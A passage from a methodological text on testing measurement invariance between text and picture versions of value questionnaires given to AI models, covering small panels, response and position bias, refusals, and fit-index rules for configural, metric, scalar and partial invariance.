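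The two formats could have identical loadings and intercepts while ηT and ηP correlate at only 0.3. Each format would then measure something consistently, but a model's willingness to help in text would be a poor predictor of its willingness in pictures. Multi-group analysis does not estimate this correlation.

With eight items in two formats, there are 16 observed variables, which have 16 × 17/2 = 136 distinct variances and covariances. If the analyst fixes the variance of each latent variable at 1, the model has 41 parameters before intercepts:

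| Parameters | Number |
|---|---|
| Loadings | 16 |
| Residual variances | 16 |
| Covariances between residuals of matching items | 8 |
| Correlation between the latent variables | 1 |
| Total | 41 |

The remaining 95 degrees of freedom make the model testable in principle, but their number does not depend on how many respondents there are. With 25 AI models as respondents, each of the 136 quantities is a rough estimate. An observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.75. With 100 independent AI models, the interval would still run from 0.34 to 0.63.

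### A few dozen related models

Many models are also related, because developers build several from one base model or train one on another's output. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of an inventor. Of the 93 models with a relative in the panel, 56 gave answers most similar to a relative's, compared with 43 expected by chance.

If a panel has ten families of three models, and scores within a family correlate at 0.5, the 30 models are as informative about the average as 30/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 15 independent models. Twenty unrelated models would be more informative, so an evaluator should look for new families before adding more models from existing ones.

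Models from the same developer do not always give similar answers, so it can be unclear which models to group together. Plisiecki and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on their main component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, while the highest score of any model was 8.05. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares its own method with PhyloLM, which infers ancestry from output. PhyloLM treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the response as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. The two methods rank pairs of models differently, so an analyst would benefit from trying more than one grouping.

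Once the families are defined, the analyst can resample whole families instead of single models, or leave out one family at a time as Contreras did. These checks need enough families. Lin warns that the usual corrections for clustering can understate uncertainty with fewer than roughly 20 clusters, and Contreras had only 17 developers. With fewer than about five clusters, according to Lin, the results are essentially descriptive.

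Shorter scales leave fewer parameters to estimate. With four items per format, the two-form model has 21 parameters and is fitted to 36 variances and covariances. However, four items cover less of the construct than eight.

Repeated sampling also reduces noise. If a single answer has a noise variance of 0.36, the average of 30 independent runs has a noise variance of 0.012. When the probability of each answer is available, the evaluator can calculate the expected answer directly. In Contreras's study, expected answers agreed almost perfectly with averages over runs (r = 0.999). Neither method adds respondents, so Contreras weighted the runs to keep the effective sample size at 25.

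Bayesian analysis can stabilise the estimates by combining the data with prior expectations, for example that an item's loadings in text and pictures probably differ by less than 0.2. With 25 models, such a prior may supply much of the evidence for equal loadings, so the analyst should show how the result changes under wider priors. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) explores priors that a language model derives from the meaning of the items. The items' wording contributed substantially to the structure found this way. Priors based on written items could therefore pull the picture loadings towards the text loadings and make the formats look more alike than they are.

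Lin recommends simulation for planning complex designs. The evaluator specifies plausible loadings, family resemblance and a difference worth detecting, such as two picture loadings of 0.4 instead of 0.8. They then generate perhaps 1,000 artificial panels of the planned size and count how often the analysis finds the difference. That rate can depend heavily on the test used. In a similar check in CogBattery, one criterion detected a grouping of tasks in 97 of 100 matrices and another in only 26. If the planned analysis would usually miss the difference, a non-significant result is not evidence of invariance.

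### Refusals

A small panel becomes smaller when models refuse to answer. Contreras lost less than 0.1% of any model's answers this way, but refusals can be a serious problem in other studies. Plisiecki and colleagues treated unusable answers as missing and estimated loadings only from models with complete answers to a questionnaire. Four of their 135 analyses had fewer than five models with complete answers.

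Refusals can also look like an effect of format. For example, if models A, B and C have expected answers of 3.8, 3.0 and 2.2 in text, their average is 3.0. If C refuses every picture item and the others answer as before, the average for pictures is 3.4, although no model has become more helpful. Averaging only A and B in both formats removes the false difference, but the conclusion then applies only to models that answer picture items. The two-form model can keep C and use its text answers to help estimate its missing picture answers. This works if refusal depends only on answers the analyst has, but not if C refuses because of what it would have said about the pictures.

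The refusals themselves are worth analysing. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) codes each response as an answer or a non-answer and compares the same model and item in Chinese and English. The same comparison works for text and pictures. Suppose 25 models each receive eight items in both formats, giving 200 pairs of responses. In 20 pairs the model refuses only the picture version, and in 5 it refuses only the text version. McNemar's test, which uses only these 25 pairs, gives (20 − 5)²/(20 + 5) = 9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the test assumes that the pairs are independent, and if two related models account for 16 of the 20 picture-only refusals, the result mostly reflects one model family.

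Evaluators should therefore decide before collecting data what counts as a refusal, how many valid runs a model needs and whether to repeat a refused question. The limit on repeats must be the same in both formats. If they allow five attempts with pictures but only one with text, the picture scores will include answers given after a refusal, which the text scores will leave out.

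## The same structure in each format (configural invariance)

Two formats have configural invariance when the same items depend on the same latent variables in both. Suppose we add four items about following rules to the questionnaire about strangers: returning a library book on time, waiting at a red light on an empty street, paying for a one-stop bus ride and declaring a small purchase to customs. Configural invariance then requires that, in both text and pictures, items 1 to 4 load only on willingness to help strangers and items 5 to 8 load only on respect for rules. The loadings may still differ in size between formats.

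The analyst writes this pattern down before looking at the answers, then fits it to both formats, estimating every loading the pattern allows. If the same AI models answered in both formats, the two patterns belong in a single two-form model. The analyst then checks how closely the pattern reproduces the observed covariances and whether the loadings make sense.

### Checking the fit

Analysts usually judge fit with two indices, the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). Both start from χ² (chi-squared), which measures how far the observed covariances are from those that the pattern implies. If the pattern is correct, χ² is on average equal to its degrees of freedom (df), so an excess of χ² over df suggests misfit. With N respondents:

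CFI = 1 − (excess for the pattern) / (excess for a baseline in which no items correlate)

RMSEA = √[(excess for the pattern) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI measures how much better the pattern fits the data than a model that assumes no correlations, and RMSEA measures the misfit per degree of freedom. Common rules of thumb for acceptable fit are a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08.

Suppose 100 AI models answer the eight items in text. Items about the same value correlate at 0.5, and items about different values do not correlate. The pattern has 17 parameters (eight loadings, eight residual variances and one correlation between the latent variables) for 36 variances and covariances, which leaves 19 degrees of freedom. If χ² is 22, it exceeds the degrees of freedom by 3. The baseline has 28 degrees of freedom and a χ² of about 258, an excess of 230. CFI is then 1 − 3/230 = 0.99 and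 RMSEA is √(3/(19 × 99)) = 0.04, so the pattern fits well.

Now suppose the evaluator used cartoons for the shopping, the lost stranger, the library book and the red light, and photographs for the other four items. Some AI models give higher ratings to anything in a cartoon, and others to anything in a photograph. Items in the same style then correlate at 0.5, whichever value they concern, and items in different styles do not correlate. The excess for the original pattern rises to about 115, so CFI falls to 0.50 and RMSEA rises to 0.25. The estimates also look wrong, because the four items in one style load strongly, the other four hardly load at all, and the two latent variables correlate at nearly 1.

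The evaluator can see this failure only because they mixed the styles within each value. If all the helping items were cartoons and all the rule items were photographs, grouping by style would look the same as grouping by value, and the pattern would fit well even if the answers depended only on style.

An evaluator can repair some failures by redrawing or dropping an item. For example, when Zhang and Ma compared personas with people, DeepSeek's departures from the expected structure mainly involved one item about openness. But when Qwen received the task instructions without personal details, agreeableness dropped out of the structure entirely, so that trait could not be compared.

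The two indices can also disagree. Contreras's strict model had a poor CFI of 0.528 but an acceptable RMSEA of 0.079. The model covered 100 items, so RMSEA spreads the misfit over thousands of degrees of freedom, while CFI still reflects the model's failure to account for much of the correlation among items. CFI tends to fall as the number of items per factor rises, and it improved to 0.813 when Contreras kept only the six strongest items for each factor. An evaluator should therefore compare formats on the same number of items and check the loadings as well as the indices.

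### Whether the structure exists in text

Comparing formats assumes that the text answers have the expected structure, and often they do not. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) analyzed five language models' answers to a questionnaire about how students regulate their own learning. CFI ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 and RMSEA from 0.07 to 0.14, and merging two of the five expected factors made almost no difference. Lin treats a collapsed factor structure as a strong sign that configural invariance may fail, but not as a formal test of it.

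Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models as substitutes for survey respondents. Their data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items about work performance, work engagement and attitudes to change. Each model answered as up to 100 of these employees, using a profile of 11 facts about each one, such as age, role and sector.

The items form 12 subscales, which the models' answers often failed to distinguish. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared correlations between items on different subscales with correlations between items on the same subscale. If the ratio is 0.85 or more, the two subscales are hard to distinguish. On average, 67% of subscale pairs reached this threshold in the models' answers, compared with 33% in the human answers. The researchers hypothesize that a model may reduce a detailed persona to "hardworking" and answer every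 question about work accordingly.

They also measured the congruence between the models' loadings and the human ones. Since the procedure pairs up the factors that match best, even unrelated solutions can look similar. To measure this effect, they shuffled the item labels 500 times for each model and questionnaire. On the engagement questionnaire, the average congruence was 0.86, but shuffled labels gave 0.76, and for 10 of the 37 models the match was no better than chance. On the work-performance questionnaire, the average was 0.83 against 0.37 for shuffled labels, and all 30 models with a usable solution matched the human loadings better than chance. An evaluator who compares text loadings with picture loadings needs the same check for chance agreement.

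### What Meyer and colleagues measured

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) treated each of 56 models as one respondent in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, whereas the respondents in the audit were personas. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 were proprietary. They answered a 300-item inventory of the Big Five personality traits and 24 measures of risk preference, some questionnaires and some choices between gambles. Counting each personality trait separately gives 29 instruments. The models received each item in a new conversation, at temperature zero. The human comparison data came from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

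The researchers wanted to know whether models differ because of their traits or because of response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item asks. Their equation for an answer is:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ (theta) is the respondent's trait expressed on that scale, b is the respondent's bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool". Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves:

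forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

A higher trait raises the forward mean and lowers the reverse mean, while a higher bias raises both. Across respondents, the constant 2m has no effect on the covariance and the cross terms cancel, so:

covariance = Var(b) − Var(θ)

The forward and reverse means therefore correlate negatively if respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positively if they differ more in bias. If trait and bias are independent, the share of the variance that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ (rho) is this correlation.

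Meyer and colleagues found opposite signs in models and people on all five traits:

| Trait | Correlation in 56 models | Correlation in 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

By the formula, response bias explains 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. The five models that gave the same number for every item do not account for this result, because without them the correlations still range from +0.55 to +0.74, a bias share of roughly 78–87%. Difficulty with words like "not" does not explain it either, since removing the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the correlations by no more than 0.08.

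The same bias makes unbalanced questionnaires look reliable. On questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 in the models. Cronbach's alpha, a standard reliability coefficient that rises with these correlations, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced questionnaires, the average correlation was about zero. Across the 29 questionnaires, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items in models, but at only −0.41 in people. The pattern held for all ten prompting methods the researchers tried.

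Response bias is broader than acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect in people. Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so acquiescence cannot be the whole explanation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split on yes/no questions, with some models strongly inclined towards "yes" and others towards "no".

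### How a response bias can pass the test

In the original example, any two of the four helping items have a covariance of 0.64 because models differ in their willingness to help. Suppose instead that all the models are equally willing, but their response biases have a variance of 0.64. Any two items still have a covariance of 0.64, since the same bias affects both. A single latent variable fits these answers as well as before, with the same loadings of 0.8, but the variable now represents a preference for high numbers.

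The consequence for configural invariance follows in four steps:

1. A configural test examines which items vary together in each format.
2. If all the items are forward-keyed, a response bias makes them vary together in the same way as a shared value would.
3. Models can differ in response bias both in text and in pictures.
4. Therefore, forward-keyed items can fit one latent variable in both formats even if they measure no value in either.

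Meyer and colleagues' evidence supports the third premise for text. For pictures, *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) found that model families differ greatly in how much the position of the correct answer affects their accuracy on questions about where objects are in an image. The researchers divided each model's accuracy with the correct answer in its worst position by its accuracy with the answer in its best position. LLaVA models scored 0.33 to 0.67 and always favoured the first position, while Qwen models scored at least 0.85. If the picture for "agree" always came first, LLaVA models would seem to agree more than Qwen models on every item, so the items would correlate.

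The biases in the two formats don't have to be the same. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within one inventory or type of instrument than between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. A model might therefore prefer high numbers in the text format and the first picture in the image format. Each preference could produce a single latent variable in its own format, and the configural test would pass.

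Measuring several values at once gives some protection against a shared bias, but only if the analyst checks more than the model's fit. A bias that affects all eight items makes the helping items correlate with the rule items too. The two-variable pattern can still fit, but a correlation of nearly 1 between the latent variables is a sign that the questionnaire may be measuring one thing instead of two.

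Reverse-keyed items provide a stronger check. In the example, a forward and a reverse item have a covariance of −0.64 if models differ only in willingness, and +0.64 if they differ only in bias. The analyst has to check the signs of the loadings, because a pattern that specifies only which loadings are zero fits both cases. When models differ in both willingness and bias, the pattern for each format needs a second latent variable for bias, with the same positive loading on every unreversed answer.

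### Better models and other questions

The problem might matter less for the systems most people use, since proprietary models are less biased. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, these models were significantly less biased than open models on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Across the ten proprietary models, forward and reverse means were still positively correlated, though more weakly, and ten models are too few for a firm conclusion. Larger open models were slightly less biased on each trait, but none of the correlations between size and bias was significant.

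A small bias can also account for most of the variance if the models hardly differ in the trait being measured. Suppose biases have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but developers have trained all the models towards similar values, so the trait has a standard deviation of 0.1. Bias then accounts for 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 80% of the variance. Newer models may well be less biased than those tested in spring 2026, but an evaluator would also need to know how much they differ in the trait.

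The other objection is that personality and risk are not values. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to other domains, and there is evidence that results depend on the items used. On Contreras's questionnaire about AI behaviour, the models had a gap of at most 0.22 points between forward- and reverse-keyed items on each factor, although two of the five factors had few reverse-keyed items left. The same models had a gap of 0.635 points on a standard extraversion scale, where alpha was 0.932 with only the forward-keyed items and 0.167 with all of them.

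In the audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, forward and reverse items correlated negatively in all 31 models tested for this, as they do in people. This does not necessarily contradict Meyer and colleagues, because the correlations were across personas played by one model. If a model has the same bias in every role, the bias adds a constant to all its answers and does not affect the correlations. Bias does differ between models in the audit. Their tendency to agree ranged from 0.54 human standard deviations lower than people's to 1.26 higher. Personas can therefore hide a bias that would matter when comparing different models.

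The bias is also likely to cause particular trouble for values, because Schwartz's theory says that opposing values, such as benevolence and achievement, should correlate negatively. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) stresses that the theory's circular structure depends heavily on these negative correlations. If two opposing values have a covariance of −0.3, all the items are forward-keyed, and the bias has a variance of 0.5, the observed covariance is +0.2, so the values no longer appear opposed.

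Models may nevertheless represent the relations between values quite well. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to Schwartz's ten values. Two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among these directions, and the directions were arranged similarly to the values in Schwartz's theory. This does not show that models differ in their values, or that a questionnaire would detect such differences.

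One way to avoid the problem is to make respondents choose between values. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models and 35 people rank 140 moral statements into nine levels of priority, with a fixed number of statements at each level. A model cannot rank every statement highly, because only eight can go in the top level. Value structures differed considerably between model families. Like the children's picture survey, however, the method cannot show whether endorsement rises or falls overall. A model may also favour statements near the start of the list, so the order needs shuffling.

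None of this evidence shows the share of bias when different models answer a values questionnaire in text and pictures. An evaluator can estimate it by including reverse-keyed value items in both formats and correlating the mean scores on the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

### One model in two formats

The equations also work for a single model, without a panel. The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the forward and reverse means. The bias estimate is half their sum, minus the midpoint. Suppose a model answers items about helping strangers on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3:

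| Format | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4 | (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8 |
| Pictures | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3 + (3.8 − 3.0)/2 = 3.4 | (3.8 + 3.0)/2 − 3 = 0.4 |

The forward-keyed score fell by 0.4, although the trait did not change. An evaluator who used only forward-keyed items would report that pictures make the model less helpful, while one who used only reverse-keyed items would report the opposite, because the score on those items rises from 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 in text to 6 − 3.0 = 3.0 in pictures. Weighting both kinds of item equally gives a score of 3.4 in each format.

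This calculation assumes that the bias is equally strong for forward and reverse items, and that reverse-keyed items measure the opposite of forward-keyed ones. If the reverse-keyed drawings are ambiguous, some of the apparent change in bias may be a change in content.

### Balanced pictures

The evaluator can make a reverse-keyed scene by drawing the opposite behaviour. One drawing shows a person picking up a stranger's shopping, and another, which should otherwise match, shows the same person walking past. The model rates how likely it would be to act like the person in each drawing. Walking past is an imperfect opposite, since the person might be late for work, so the evaluator should include several reverse-keyed scenes.

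Many opinions have no opposite that anyone could draw. For these, Meyer and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, reversing the response scale on half the items, so that 5 means "completely" for some and "not at all" for others. Reversing the scale on every item did not solve the problem in their experiments, because the bias still ran in one direction. Reversing it on half the items could separate a preference for high numbers from the value being measured. It would not remove a preference for the word "completely", because that preference would follow the word to whichever number it labels.

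When the answers are pictures, as in ValueGround, the evaluator needs to swap both their positions and their labels. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), five AI judges received 729 captions, each with two images, and chose the image that matched the caption better. All five favoured the image they saw first. One judge chose the image human annotators preferred 86.6% of the time when that image came first, but only 45.1% of the time when it came second. Position moved this judge's result about 21 percentage points either side of an average of about 66%. A model with the same bias but no opinion on a value item would seem to agree about 71% of the time if the picture for "agree" always came first.

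Two positions and two labels give four arrangements of each pair:

| Image for "agree" | Label of that image |
|---|---|
| First | A |
| First | B |
| Second | A |
| Second | B |

The average over all four arrangements estimates the model's preference for the content. The difference between the first and second positions estimates the effect of position, and the difference between labels A and B estimates the effect of the label. If the evaluator only swaps the images and always calls the first one A, the effects of position and label can't be separated.

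Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested a similar remedy on written options about images. Seven vision-language models chose an option label without writing out any reasoning. Reversing the list of options changed 3.5–36% of their answers on most datasets, and 30–45% on MMMU, a test with university-level questions. For four Qwen models, averaging over every rotation of the list, so that each option appeared in each position, reduced these changes by a factor of 1.1 to 6.6. Averaging removes the effect of position completely if each position adds a fixed amount to an option's score (on a logarithmic scale). In practice, some dependence on order remained, so evaluators should report how often answers still change.

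Subtracting a model's overall tendency to choose "agree" can remove real information about its values. Zhang tried a related correction on A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, by dividing out the models' average preference for each answer. That preference correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with how often the answer was correct, so the correction removed real information. Similarly, a model that often agrees with statements about helping strangers may do so because it is willing to help. Swapping the images avoids this problem because it changes only the position of the content.

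Placing the image before or after the written question can also create order effects. *Where the Image Sits* (2026) describes two useful controls. One replaces the image with a plain grey one to separate the effect of its position from that of its content, and the other permutes the option labels. An evaluator can fix the order of image and question for the main comparison and reverse it in a smaller sample to see whether the answers change. For eight paired items, the four arrangements take 32 requests per run, and the smaller sample adds a few more. This is usually much easier than adding another model family to the panel.

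## Equal loadings and equal intercepts (metric and scalar invariance)

Under configural invariance, the items in each format respond to the same latent variables, but the scores may not be on the same scale, just as two thermometers can both respond to temperature but use different units. A degree Fahrenheit is smaller than a degree Celsius, so even the difference between two readings depends on the thermometer. Metric invariance gives the two formats the same unit, but their zeros may still differ. For example, a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the two scales have different zeros, so only differences match. Scalar invariance gives the formats the same zero as well as the same unit.

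### Equal loadings

Under metric invariance (λᵢT = λᵢP for every item i), an evaluator can compare how willingness to help strangers relates to other variables in the two formats. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, list covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients as the statistics that can be compared. Metric invariance alone does not permit comparisons of average levels.

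Suppose two of the four drawings are so cluttered that the loadings of their items fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The average loading in pictures is then (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.5. No AI model has become more or less willing to help, but the average answers change:

| AI model | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A (η = 1) | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| B (η = 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C (η = −1) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Gap between A and C | 1.6 | 1.0 |
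| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Unequal loadings distort comparisons of how willingness relates to other variables. If willingness rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in an AI model's size, the average answer rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in text but by only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in pictures. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that size has less effect on willingness when the strangers appear in drawings.

The problem is visible in the covariances between items. In text, every pair of items has a covariance of 0.64. In pictures, the covariance is still 0.64 between the two clear drawings, but it falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 between a clear drawing and a cluttered one, and to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 between the two cluttered ones. A change in how much the AI models differ in willingness could not cause this pattern, because it would multiply all the covariances by the same factor.

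If all four loadings fell to 0.4, however, every covariance would be 0.16. Loadings of 0.8 would produce the same covariances if the standard deviation of willingness fell from 1 to 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.16. A test of metric invariance would therefore pass. The test can detect loadings that change relative to each other, but not loadings that all change by the same factor.

### Equal intercepts

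When the intercepts are equal as well as the loadings, the expected average scores can differ only if average willingness differs. Scalar invariance therefore allows the evaluator to compare average willingness between text and images.

Now suppose the loadings stay at 0.8, but the drawing for the bus-fare item shows a crying child at the stop, which raises the item's intercept from 3.0 to 4.2. The average over the four items rises by 1.2/4 = 0.3 for every AI model. An evaluator who assumes scalar invariance will interpret this as an increase in willingness of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations, although willingness has not changed.

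AI models' scores can still be compared when all the models are tested in pictures, but not when some are tested in pictures and others in text. Suppose AI model D has η = 0.7 and is tested only in pictures. Its expected score is 3.0 + 0.56 + 0.3 = 3.86, slightly above A's 3.8 in text, although A is more willing to help. Readers could make the same mistake when comparing one developer's results from a written questionnaire with another's from an illustrated version.

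Even scalar invariance does not fully justify comparing individual scores in this way. Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that the same score implies the same expected level of the trait in two groups only if they also have equal latent means and equal omega coefficients. Omega is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the latent variable. If the error variance of each item is 0.36 in text and 1.44 in pictures, omega is 0.88 for the four text items and 0.64 for the four picture items. If average willingness is zero in both, a score of 3.8 implies an expected η of 0.88 in text but only 0.64 in pictures, because measurement error is likely to account for more of a high score on the noisier picture items.

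### Testing one level at a time

Analysts test these requirements by fitting a series of statistical models, each adding constraints to the one before. With four items in two formats, the two-form model has eight observed variables, which supply 36 variances and covariances and eight means.

| Statistical model | Constraint added | Parameter released | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | None | None | 15 |
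| Metric | Four pairs of equal loadings | Standard deviation of η in pictures | 18 |
| Scalar | Four pairs of equal intercepts | Mean of η in pictures | 21 |

A latent variable has no natural scale, so in the configural model the analyst has to set the mean of η to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in both formats. Equal loadings give both formats the same unit, so the analyst can estimate the standard deviation for pictures relative to text. Equal intercepts give them the same zero point, so the analyst can also estimate the mean for pictures. Each step removes four parameters and adds one.

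Adding constraints can only raise χ² or leave it unchanged. The chi-square difference test checks whether χ² rises by more than chance would explain. If the new constraints are true, the rise follows a χ² distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of free parameters they remove. With three degrees of freedom, the rise averages 3 and exceeds 7.81 only 5% of the time.

*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) illustrates a common result with human respondents. In one dataset, constraining loadings to be equal raised χ² by 4.08 with three degrees of freedom, which is well within chance. Constraining thresholds (the equivalent of intercepts for ordered answers) to be equal raised it by 38.5 with five degrees of freedom, far above the 11.07 needed for significance. The general pattern was the same across the study's datasets, so it relied on partial invariance.

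The test is very strict in large samples. The expected rise in χ² is roughly the degrees of freedom plus the misfit per respondent times the number of respondents. If three constraints add a misfit of 0.02 per respondent, χ² should rise by about 3.6 with 30 respondents and 63 with 3,000. The same trivial difference therefore usually passes in the small sample and almost always fails in the large one.

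### The .01 rule

Analysts therefore often look at the change in CFI instead. In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold simulated comparisons of two groups and examined how 20 fit indices changed when they added invariance constraints. They recommended three, including CFI, because changes in these indices did not depend on sample size or model complexity. Their work is the usual source for the rule that a drop in CFI of more than 0.01 indicates a failure of invariance. *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007) recommended cut-offs for each level of invariance, and analysts who follow it often also require RMSEA to rise by no more than 0.015.

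In a panel of 25 AI models, chance can easily move CFI by more than 0.01. Suppose the four helping items have an error variance of 0.36 each, and willingness in text correlates 0.9 with willingness in pictures. For the baseline with no correlations, χ² then exceeds its degrees of freedom by about 120 with 25 AI models and by about 5,000 with 1,000. If constraining the intercepts to be equal raises χ² from 20 to 25 and the degrees of freedom from 18 to 21, the excess grows from 2 to 4. A rise in χ² at least this large happens about one time in six when the intercepts really are equal. With 25 AI models, it lowers CFI by 2/120 = 0.017, and the rule rejects invariance. With 1,000, it lowers CFI by only 2/5,000 = 0.0004.

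The rule can also be too lenient. If pictures raise one of the four intercepts by 0.2, CFI falls by about 0.008 on average, so the difference would tend to go undetected even in a very large panel. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy found that a much stricter limit of 0.002 generally worked well in their simulations. Chen found that fit changes less when groups differ in size, which makes a fixed cut-off less sensitive. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* reviews evidence that the usual cut-offs do not generalise well, and *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data* warns that cut-offs from continuous data often work poorly with ordered answers.

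The choice of rule may affect what researchers conclude. Putnick and Bornstein's (2016) review of published tests, *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that studies that reported indices such as CFI tended to achieve higher levels of invariance. This is only an association, but we would expect it if these indices are easier to satisfy than the chi-square test.

For a small panel, an estimate with an interval is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict on invariance. With 25 AI models and the error variance above, an analyst can estimate how far the bus-fare item rose relative to the other three to within about 0.4. That precision is enough to establish a rise of 1.2 but not one of 0.2. If the analyst reports "0.2, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.6", readers can see that the item may have changed a little, quite a lot or not at all.

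### Freeing an item (partial invariance)

The picture of the crying child raises the average answer to the bus-fare item by 1.2 and leaves the averages for the other three items unchanged. Under scalar invariance and equal loadings, all four averages should change by the same amount, so the scalar model estimates a change of about 0.3 for each and fits badly. The analyst can fix this by letting the bus-fare item have a different intercept in each format. The estimated change in willingness then falls from 0.375 to 0, because the other three items did not change, and the bus-fare item's intercept for pictures is estimated at 4.2.

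This is partial scalar invariance. Freeing one or more loadings gives partial metric invariance in the same way. The evaluator should then compare the latent means, because the raw average over all four items still includes the extra 0.3.

Leitgöb and colleagues describe a convention that partial invariance requires at least two items with equal loadings and intercepts. They cite a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient, and a later, more detailed simulation that found it sufficient under various conditions. Putnick and Bornstein found that researchers reported partial invariance for about a third of tests, so this disagreement affects a good deal of published work.

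Partial invariance depends on choosing the right items to keep equal. In the example, an analyst could instead hold the bus-fare item equal and free the other three. Willingness would then seem to have risen by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, and the other three intercepts would seem to have fallen by 1.2. Both versions fit the answers equally well, so the analyst has to choose between them on other grounds. The first is more plausible because it requires only one item to have changed, and the drawing contains an obvious reason for that change.

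Freeing the bus-fare item also changes what the evaluator is measuring. If the construct includes generosity with money and no other item involves money, the corrected comparison no longer covers that part of the construct. If the picture really makes AI models more generous with money but not with their time, the corrected comparison would miss that effect. An evaluator should therefore report the freed item separately.

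### Allowing small differences (approximate invariance)

Sometimes the differences are small and spread across items, so no single item stands out. If the four intercepts change by 0.1, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.05, the average stays the same, but an exact test will reject scalar invariance once the panel is large enough. Methods for approximate invariance allow for such differences.

The Bayesian method gives the difference between two matching parameters a prior distribution centred on zero. Leitgöb and colleagues use a variance of 0.01 as an illustration. The standard deviation is then 0.1, so differences beyond about ±0.2 are unlikely under the prior. Reducing the variance moves the analysis away from the configural model and towards exact invariance. One way to choose the variance is to try several values and keep the smallest at which the model still fits well.

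The method works best when there are many small differences that cancel out, and badly when one difference is large. In the bus-fare example, the prior would pull the deviating intercept towards equality, distorting the others. The method's advantages have also appeared mainly in comparisons of many groups, such as countries. It may therefore suit an evaluation with 20 illustration styles better than a simple comparison of text with pictures.

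A second method, alignment, assumes that most parameters are equal and a few are very different. It starts from the configural model and searches for the latent means and standard deviations that minimise non-invariance. In the bus-fare example, the intercepts differ by 0, 0, 0 and 1.2 if willingness did not change, and by −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.9 if it rose by 0.375. Alignment selects the first solution because only one item deviates in it. This automates the choice an analyst makes in partial invariance, but relies on a similar assumption about how many items have changed.

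### Thresholds for ordered answers

When an AI model has to give ordered answers, such as whole numbers from 1 to 5, the usual statistical model assumes a continuous tendency behind each answer, equal to the intercept plus the loading times η plus an error. Thresholds divide this tendency into categories. With thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, a tendency of 3.8 becomes an answer of 4.

A format can move one threshold without moving the others. For example, a vivid scene might make "completely" seem less extreme, lowering the top threshold from 4.5 to 4.0. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.6, model A will answer 5 about 12% of the time in text and 37% in pictures, which raises its average answer by 0.25. Model C almost never reaches the top category in either format, so its average hardly changes. In the linear model, this would look like a higher loading for pictures, because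 the gap between A and C is larger there.

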